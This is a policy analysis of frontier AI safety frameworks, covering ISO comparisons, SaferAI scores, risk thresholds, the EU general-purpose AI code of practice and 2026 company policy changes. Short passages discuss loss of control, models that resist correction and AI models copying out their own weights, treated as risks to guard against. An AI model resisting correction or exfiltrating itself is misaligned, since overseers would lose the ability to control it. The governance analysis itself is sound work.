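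Neither reply defends thresholds without probabilities. In *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also calls for more precision, recommending that companies define verifiable risk thresholds. Later events give the replies some support on the political question. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own.

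### The Oxford comparison, stage by stage

In October 2025, Ziosi and 22 co-authors, including Campos, published a more systematic comparison through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They measured the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta against ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (safety in product standards) and ISO 14971 (medical devices). They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because they wanted to compare risk management rather than the running of a whole organisation.

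ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk and gives oversight bodies the separate job of checking on management. The companies name a responsible person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but only some describe a separate overseer. Most also lack a clear commitment to provide enough staff and money. The companies go beyond the standards in other respects. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO standard in the comparison explicitly covers. OpenAI's framework provides for outsiders to test its models and attack its safeguards, which the standards rarely mention.

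Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting risk criteria should decide how to measure likelihood and consequences and how to account for combinations of risks. The companies use capability thresholds as their criteria and seldom explain how they chose them. Anthropic, among the most explicit, offered a loose analogy with biosafety levels. Nobody can tell whether a company's top thresholds for cyberattacks and biology represent the same level of risk. The standards start from a system's intended use, so they are as hard to apply to general-purpose models as the NIST framework's Map function. Ziosi and colleagues suggest the approach would work better for models a company uses internally, because the company knows what they are for.

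Under the standards, risk identification is a procedure for finding risks, but the companies mostly start with a list. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense in a threshold policy, but a severe danger that nobody knows how to test for may then get no threshold. Meta came closer to an open search by holding workshops with outside experts. Many companies mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, but often don't make clear whether the testers are looking for new risks or checking safeguards against known ones.

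In risk analysis, the companies rely mainly on model evaluations, while the standards recommend combining several techniques when events are very uncertain. The companies rarely explain how a test score translates into a likelihood or a severity. But they have introduced evaluation triggers, which Guide 51 lacks. Microsoft first tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and assesses it more deeply only if it finds them, which saves effort when a company has many risks to cover. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with earlier ones to decide how much testing it needs. A medical device maker may use similar comparisons under ISO 14971, but only after systematically working out how the differences between two devices could create hazards. The AI companies do not say whether they do this analysis.

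Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk both before and after an organisation adds safeguards. Microsoft does both, but few other companies clearly separate the two steps. Meta ties each risk level to a definite decision: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 offers a looser set of options, including doing nothing further.

For risk treatment, the companies list protections that ISO/IEC 23894 mostly lacks, such as misuse filters, fine-tuning and staged release. The standards require an organisation to justify its choice of treatment, plan how to carry it out and check whether it worked. OpenAI was unusual in explaining how it would select safeguards and decide whether they were sufficient. Guide 51 also ranks inherently safe design above guards, and guards above information for users. By that ranking, training a model that can't help make a weapon is better than putting a filter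 on one that can.

This comparison covers only published texts, so a company that analyses likelihood carefully in private would look no better than one that never analyses it.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026), Lily Stelling, Campos and colleagues at SaferAI quantified many of the same gaps. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more reviewed them all. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion.

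| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33 per cent, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere was last with 8.

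No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable limit on safeguard failure, such as requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the others scored at most 10 per cent.

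These results support Campos's first two objections but do not independently confirm them, because he is an author of both works and SaferAI derived the criteria from its own proposed framework. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The scores measure whether a company made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A company could score well with a threshold set too high for any model to reach. Rankings also depend heavily on what the scorer counts. For example, another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

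The SaferAI team also compared successive versions of two frameworks. Google DeepMind first defined one threshold as accelerating AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, then changed it to a "substantial" acceleration from historical rates. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its promises. In 2023, Campos had doubted that companies would raise their ambitions over time, and these changes are consistent with that. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

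The low scores probably have more than one cause. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) distinguish problems that lack scientific consensus from those where companies fail to apply what experts already agree on. The low governance scores seem to reflect mostly a failure to apply known methods, since banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. Estimating the risk of a frontier model looks more like an unsolved scientific problem, and even the best practices in that part of the table together score only 39 per cent.

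Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader assessment, finds similar gaps. It credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks, but finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. None of the nine companies graded got better than a C+ for safety overall, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

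### A weaker model can carry more risk

Measuring a model's capability without estimating the resulting risk can change which model looks dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its capability threshold at 60 points on a test of cyberattack skill. It offers Model A to a small group of customers with strong safeguards, and Model B to the general public with light filtering.

| | Model A | Model B |
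|---|---|---|
| Capability score (threshold 60) | 70 | 50 |
| Users | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Attempted attacks per user per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that the model's help makes an attack succeed | 10% | 0.1% |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the last five rows gives the expected harm per year:

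> Model A: 20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $50 million = $100,000
>
> Model B: 20,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.001 × $50 million = $20 million

Model B is below the threshold but carries 200 times the expected harm of Model A. A policy based only on the score would require extra safeguards for Model A but not for Model B.

The calculation is very uncertain. The developer can count its users, and it can estimate how often its safeguards fail by attacking them. But it would have to guess how many users will attempt an attack, how often the model's help will be decisive and how much damage will follow. If each of these guesses could be ten times too high or too low, Model B's expected harm could be from $20,000 to $20 billion a year.

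Model A would become the riskier model if Model B's help were decisive in fewer than 1 in 200,000 attacks, rather than 1 in 1,000. Testers could not easily detect such a low rate, because they would need about 200,000 realistic attempts to expect a single success.

Uncertainty this large also makes the estimate easy to manipulate. Suppose the company has promised to keep expected harm below $1 million a year. A manager who wants to release Model B could assume a third as many attacks and a tenth the chance of success, which would reduce the estimate to about $670,000. A reviewer would have no data to refute either assumption, whereas an outside tester could at least repeat the capability test.

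### Using a risk limit to set the capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build risk models, which trace the steps from an AI system's capabilities to harm, and find the capability level at which risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

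Suppose the limit in the example is again $1 million a year. With Model B's users and filters, expected harm reaches that limit when the model's help is decisive in 1 attack in 20,000. Experts might judge that a model gives this much help once it scores 40. The company would then set the threshold for a public release with light filtering at 40 instead of 60, and Model B would need better safeguards. The threshold would still depend on guesses, but the company would have made them before it had a finished product to sell, and critics could challenge them in advance.

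The authors, who worked at GovAI, expected other benefits. A company could measure different dangers in the same unit, such as deaths per year, and avoid setting a strict threshold for one and a lax one for another. Because a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers could adopt better ones as they became available.

They acknowledged that estimating the risk was the main difficulty. Incident data is scarce, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. The authors suggested asking different assessors to estimate separate steps towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate.

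For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could keep a capability threshold that was too high according to its estimates, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability was very beneficial. This flexibility is sensible when estimates are unreliable, but it also lets a company bypass its own limit.

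The acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries, so there is no obvious limit to copy for AI. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate people to set that limit.

### Paired limits for risks and safeguards

In his later work, Campos kept the if-then rule but based it on a firm risk limit. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told developers to set a risk tolerance first and derive pairs of thresholds from it. One threshold in each pair applies to a key risk indicator, usually a capability score, and the other to a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Their fictional example used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60 per cent, its developer must reach level 3 on a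 scale of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold, the third follows. In the earlier example, Model B faces 2,000 attempted attacks a year, so a tolerance of $1 million determines how often its safeguards may fail:

> Maximum failure rate = $1 million ÷ (2,000 × 0.001 × $50 million) = 1%

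Model B's safeguards fail 20 per cent of the time, so they would have to become twenty times as reliable. If the developer could not achieve this, Campos and colleagues say it should stop development until it could. They also recommend that developers do most of the risk modelling before the final training run, so that the work does not delay a finished model.

The stopping rule depends on an accurate risk estimate, and Campos and colleagues conceded in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks in numbers "remains challenging". For the near term, they allowed developers to describe the harm in words and attach a probability, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also suggested surveying experts to find which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of a successful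 attack by ten percentage points. This would help relate test scores to risk, but the relationship would still be an expert guess.

Both proposals use capability as a practical trigger and would ideally have regulators set the risk limit. They differ mainly on what to do while risk estimates are poor. Campos wrote in 2023 that in risk management "we don't know" is a failure, so in his view a developer that cannot show the risk is acceptable should not proceed. Koessler and colleagues would have the developer base its decisions on what it can measure more reliably. Their approach is easier to apply today, but outsiders can check it only if the company publishes the risk limit and the reasoning that connects that limit to the capability threshold. SaferAI found no company that documented how it set a risk tolerance.

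### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

Both proposals cite aviation as an industry with a numerical limit. Under guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such event in 114,155 years of flying. The regulator, rather than the manufacturers, chose the limit, and it is public. AI regulators could also set and publish limits without any progress in measuring risk.

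The calculation would be much harder for AI developers to copy. Manufacturers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, but engineers can measure how often parts fail and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI safeguards are rarely independent in this way. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated, but a jailbreak that defeats one may well defeat the other. Attackers also look for requests that get past both.

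AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. Under a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could cause a catastrophe every day and still comply. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might suit AI companies. A yearly limit would become stricter per conversation as use grew, but it could miss slower harms, since developing a biological weapon may take several years.

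## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union regulates frontier AI by law but has not set one public numerical limit for all developers, as aviation regulators did for catastrophic failures. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, each developer sets its own limits, justifies them to a regulator and holds back any model that exceeds them. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) combines an if-then rule with most of a management system. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

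### Article 55 and the signatories

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers (usually the developers) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. European legislators therefore also started from capability, but used computing power as a proxy for it. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both in the class, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University.

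Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable or when a provider has to stop, so the drafters of the code had to work out both.

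Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, by other means. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

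The safety chapter has no practical effect for most of the smaller signatories, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of these, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025).

### From the framework to a risk estimate

Samwald and colleagues divide the chapter into ten commitments, and most of the commitments into numbered measures. They did not label any part as derived from thresholds or from management systems, so the table below classifies the parts by their resemblance to earlier policies and standards.

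| Part of the chapter | Mainly derived from | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.1) | Both | The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and the policy and criteria in an ISO system |
| Risk identification (2.1) | Management systems | The identification step in ISO 31000 |
| Model evaluations (3.2) | Thresholds | Anthropic's capability tests |
| Risk modelling and estimation (3.3, 3.4) | Management systems | The analysis step in ISO 31000 |
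| Monitoring (3.5) | Management systems | The monitoring step in ISO 31000 |
| Acceptance (4.1) | Both | Capability thresholds, and risk criteria |
| Decision to proceed (4.2) | Thresholds | The stopping rule in the Seoul commitments |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Both | Anthropic's capability reports, and the records that auditors read |
| Responsibility and risk culture (8) | Management systems | The leadership and internal audit clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 |
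| Incidents (9) | Management systems | Corrective action in ISO/IEC 42001, with legal reporting duties added |

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.1, it describes its systemic risk tiers and the safeguards it would need when a model reached each one, which is an if-then rule in outline. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier already reached, so that its engineers know when the next safeguards must be ready. Between full assessments, it runs quicker tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider release.

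The framework also covers who is responsible for the work and how the company will revise the document. The company must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it at least every twelve months, and sooner after events such as a serious incident. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance voluntarily in 2024, but the code requires signatories to do so and to plan fixes if they find a risk of further lapses. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The same deadline applies to every revision, which must include a log of what changed and why.

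To identify risks, staff then look for ways the model could contribute to five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on incident reports, experience with similar models and information from regulators. Whatever they find, they must also include four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

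The open search addresses a weakness that SaferAI found in most company frameworks. The fixed list prevents a company from missing a well-known danger through a careless search. For each risk they identify, staff write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

Under Measure 3.2, the company then tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including open-ended tests for surprises. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They also need enough time, which the drafters suggest is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one the company can already treat as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. At Seoul, companies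 had promised only to explain what part outsiders played, if any.

Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the company supplements its test results by modeling the paths from the AI system to the harm and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The code accepts estimates in words or numbers. A company can call a risk "moderate", combine "unlikely" with "high impact", or give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. An estimate of "moderate" meets the formal requirement, but a regulator would have difficulty comparing it with another company's estimate.

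Monitoring continues after release. A company might collect complaints, pay for reports of flaws, or watch malware collections and online forums for signs of misuse. Measure 3.5 also requires the company to give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply if the model is no more dangerous than an accepted one. The company may not punish researchers for publishing what they find, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

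### Measure 4.1 and the safety margin

Measure 4.1, under which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, combines the two structures. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define tiers in terms of capability, though it can add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or a risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

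The code requires each company to have a tier that its models have not reached, so a company whose model passes its top tier has to define another. Anthropic had made a similar promise but dropped it in March 2025.

For risks outside the specified four, such as discrimination or privacy breaches, a company can use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable.

Up to this point, Measure 4.1 resembles a careful if-then policy. But the company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge risk, and justify why this ensures that each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Being below a tier is therefore evidence of acceptable risk but not enough on its own. Suppose a company estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent risks, and would accept 2 per cent for any one of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

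> 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The company would still have to show that 3.9 per cent was acceptable overall.

It must also apply a safety margin when it compares a model with its criteria. The margin allows for errors in the assessment, for capability gains afterwards and for safeguards that attackers get around. In an invented example, a company sets a cyberattack tier at 60 per cent on a test of hacking tasks. Its new model scores 52 per cent. The testers know that they have tried only a few ways of prompting the model, so they allow 10 points for weak elicitation:

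> 52 + 10 = 62, which is above 60

The company must treat the model as having reached the tier, even though its score was eight points lower. It then needs the safeguards that its framework lists for that tier. It also needs to define a higher tier, perhaps at 80 per cent, so that there is still one the model has not reached.

The company could instead improve the test. Suppose engineers spend another month on better tools and prompts, and the model then scores 55 per cent. The testers now believe they have missed little, so they reduce the allowance to 3 points, for a total of 58. Better testing has raised the score but lowered the total, which gives companies a reason to test well. But the margin must also cover later improvements. If the company expects new tools to add 4 points within months of release, the total is 62 again and the model still counts as having reached the tier.

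If the margin for later improvements had been 1 point instead of 4, the total would have been 59 and the model would have stayed below the tier. The code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but gives no figure, so small judgements by the company's staff can decide a close case.

In the notation used earlier, with b as the safety margin, R as the residual risk and τ as the limit the company has set, the whole rule is roughly:

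> If C ≥ T − b, require M.
>
> In every case, proceed only if R ≤ τ.

The 2023 British guidance had nearly the same two conditions, but its check on residual risk came after a model had reached a threshold. Under the EU code, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable for every model in the systemic-risk class, including models below all of the company's tiers.

Under the stopping rule in Measure 4.2, a company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first make them acceptable, which can mean delaying, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It adds safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. Every signatory has agreed to follow this measure, whereas the stop clause in the NIST framework is introductory advice.

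The safeguards must hold up against deliberate attack. To protect the model's weights, the company must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. The drafters equate the outsiders with about ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. They define insiders to include senior research staff and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Two months earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard. A signatory must include them in its security goal, but the code does not require it to show that it could stop every one.

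### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

Before releasing a model, the company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the margins the company used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. The company also compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read what the model did. Readers of the report can judge whether the argument for release is sound, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to do.

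The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. If officials believe the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, if it sends the main justification on time. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report when something undermines the original argument, such as new tools, a serious incident or better tests.

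Commitment 8 covers the company's internal organisation. In one arrangement that would meet it, a board committee oversees the work, and the executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their teams create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and may not run research or product development. Internal auditors check the arrangement. This would divide the work Anthropic had given to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

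The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and pay or promotion that does not reward excessive risk-taking. Retaliation against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities would count as evidence of a poor culture. These are indicators rather than fixed requirements, and staff may not answer surveys candidly. They still address a weakness of capability thresholds, which are of little use if testers are afraid to report that a model has reached one.

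Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office after a serious incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submit a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of doing so. The company uses the findings in its next risk assessment, and they may show that its tiers or safeguards need to change.

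### Eight months of drafting

The code had both structures from the start, but the drafters took eight months to settle how they would fit together. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The drafting principles in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included an explicit "if-then" example: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. Companies would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier would mark where risk, without safeguards, became "intolerable", the word the British and South Korean governments had used at Seoul. The drafters named the Seoul commitments, the G7 code and the work of standards bodies among their sources.

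That draft already included board oversight and a yearly review, both taken from management systems. But it had no separate step for comparing the analysed risk with criteria. A company would go from tiers to safeguards and then to a decision, and could use a cost-benefit analysis to justify going ahead. The drafters noticed part of this problem and asked readers whether tiers of "severity" might cause confusion, since risk also depends on probability.

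Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added the missing step and called it risk evaluation. The stated main goal for this part was to stay close to existing risk-management standards. The draft also clarified that a capability is not in itself a risk. Companies could now define tiers by capability, expected harm, harmful scenarios or scale of use, and had to leave a "considerable" safety margin when they relied on test results.

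Other parts of the second draft were more exact than anything in the final code. The drafters proposed numerical targets, such as having companies devote 75 per cent as many engineering hours to elicitation for the most severe risks as to their largest non-safety project. They suggested that larger companies have a chief risk officer and an internal audit function. They also wanted companies to define tiers on a common scale where possible, so that regulators could compare them.

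The third draft, published in March 2025, contained 16 safety and security commitments for the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). The drafters dropped the numerical targets and the explicit "if-then" example. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) renamed risk evaluation "systemic risk acceptance determination", which readers are less likely to confuse with a model evaluation. The commitment on acceptance required companies to compare risks with criteria set in advance and to use the result to "inform" their decision. In the final code, companies commit to basing the decision on the result.

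Reactions to the third draft were mixed. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, praised the measure on acceptance criteria for making release decisions more transparent. But it criticised weaker transparency requirements overall and the choice of two risk categories it considered especially problematic.

The final text strengthened the code's if-then thresholds by making capability a compulsory part of every tier, and its management system by requiring companies to show that overall risk is acceptable. But it dropped the common scale, so a regulator can't easily tell whether two companies' tiers are equally strict.

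The result partly reflects who wrote it. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, later led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with risk-management standards. Another, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Measure 4.1 resembles that proposal in using capability as the practical trigger and acceptable risk as the reason for having one. The main difference is that the code lets each company, rather than a regulator, set the risk limit.

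METR, the group behind the first if-then policies, soon adopted the combined form. In August 2025, it published a sample safety framework that drew mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on its own survey of company policies (METR, 2025). Companies can copy the framework freely, and it has separate sections for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

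Each signatory chooses its own acceptable level of risk. One could set its cyberattack tier at a score of 60 per cent on a test and another at 80 per cent on the same test, and both could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

CSET concedes this point but replies that companies have to define their criteria beforehand, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release decision. This reply gives the code too much credit, because the code makes a late change visible to the AI Office but does not rule it out. A company must have approved its framework two weeks before it puts a model on the market, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it logs and explains the change.

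Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, the AI Office can question where a company sets its risk tiers. A signatory to the code must show that its criteria are appropriate and keep its framework at least state of the art. Officials can therefore object that a tier is too high, even if the company has followed every procedure in its framework.

Following the code is not a complete defence either. CSET writes that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act, but Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act reserves the formal presumption for harmonised European standards, and the drafters described the code as a possible bridge until such standards exist for general-purpose models. Companies therefore have less certainty than CSET suggests, and they cannot rely on a weak framework to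 protect them from the law.

Outsiders can check much less than the AI Office can. A company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. CSET regrets these limits because they reduce public scrutiny. The drafters allowed the removals partly to protect safeguards that would work less well if attackers knew the details. That is a good reason to withhold a filter's settings but a poor reason to withhold the level at which a tier is set. The strongest argument for thresholds in 2023 was that outsiders could check them, but under the code officials mainly do the checking.

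The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough officials to do this. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but said it had required difficult trade-offs under tight legal constraints. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

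The drafters also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to narrow the class again. Otherwise officials would have to divide their attention among many Model Reports, most of them for models well behind the frontier. They recommended updating the code regularly, for example every two years, and making emergency changes in rare cases.

### When a tier and a risk estimate disagree

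A capability tier and a risk estimate can rank models in opposite orders. In the earlier example, Model B was ten points below the threshold but carried 200 times the expected harm of the more capable Model A. A five-point safety margin would still leave Model B below the tier.

Under the EU code, the company would have to look beyond the score. The code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so the company should take it into account when it identifies and estimates the risk. If it then found the expected harm unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would prevent the release despite the low score. Model A is the opposite case. It has reached the tier, so the company needs the safeguards in its framework, however low the estimated harm. A company that faithfully applies both the tiers and the risk estimate therefore has to follow whichever is stricter.

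But the company writes the rule that connects them. It could declare any model below the tier acceptable, call the risk from Model B "moderate" and submit both statements to the AI Office. An official would then have to show that "moderate" was wrong, using guesses about attackers that are no better than the company's. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company that used a tier to avoid examining an obvious danger would have a weak case. In less obvious cases, the code does not settle how much weight an uncertain estimate should have against a measured score.

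The problem is harder for loss of control, which depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A capable model that reliably accepts correction may be safer than a weaker one that resists it. Companies can choose whether to include these tendencies in their tiers, but they must consider them when they analyse the risk. A model could therefore be below every capability tier and still be judged to pose an unacceptable risk because of its behaviour.

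A company can skip outside testing for a model that performs no better than an accepted one on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase risk. A model that has passed the full assessment can serve as the comparison for the next. Over several generations, gains that were each too small to matter could together become significant, much like the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. The company still has to judge the absolute risk of every new model, which should limit this buildup if the estimates are good.

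CSET concludes that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and SaferAI's scores for company frameworks support this. The most useful test of the combined structure would still be a case where a company's tier permits a release but its risk estimate does not, and the AI Office has to decide which to rely on.

### Enforcement and American state laws

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that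 it planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Three American states ask for less than the code, and none of their laws appears to make release depend on acceptable risk as Measure 4.2 does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they incorporate national and international standards, their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. Developers choose the thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York legislators originally voted to ban the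 release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's approach and omits the ban. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California law and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

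## Company policies rewritten in 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, revising its capability thresholds and withdrawing the implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The previous text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Under version 3.0, the company instead publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

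### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every frontier developer. If only one paused development to build safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

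The policy therefore has two lists of safeguards for each threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot promise to act alone on the second list.

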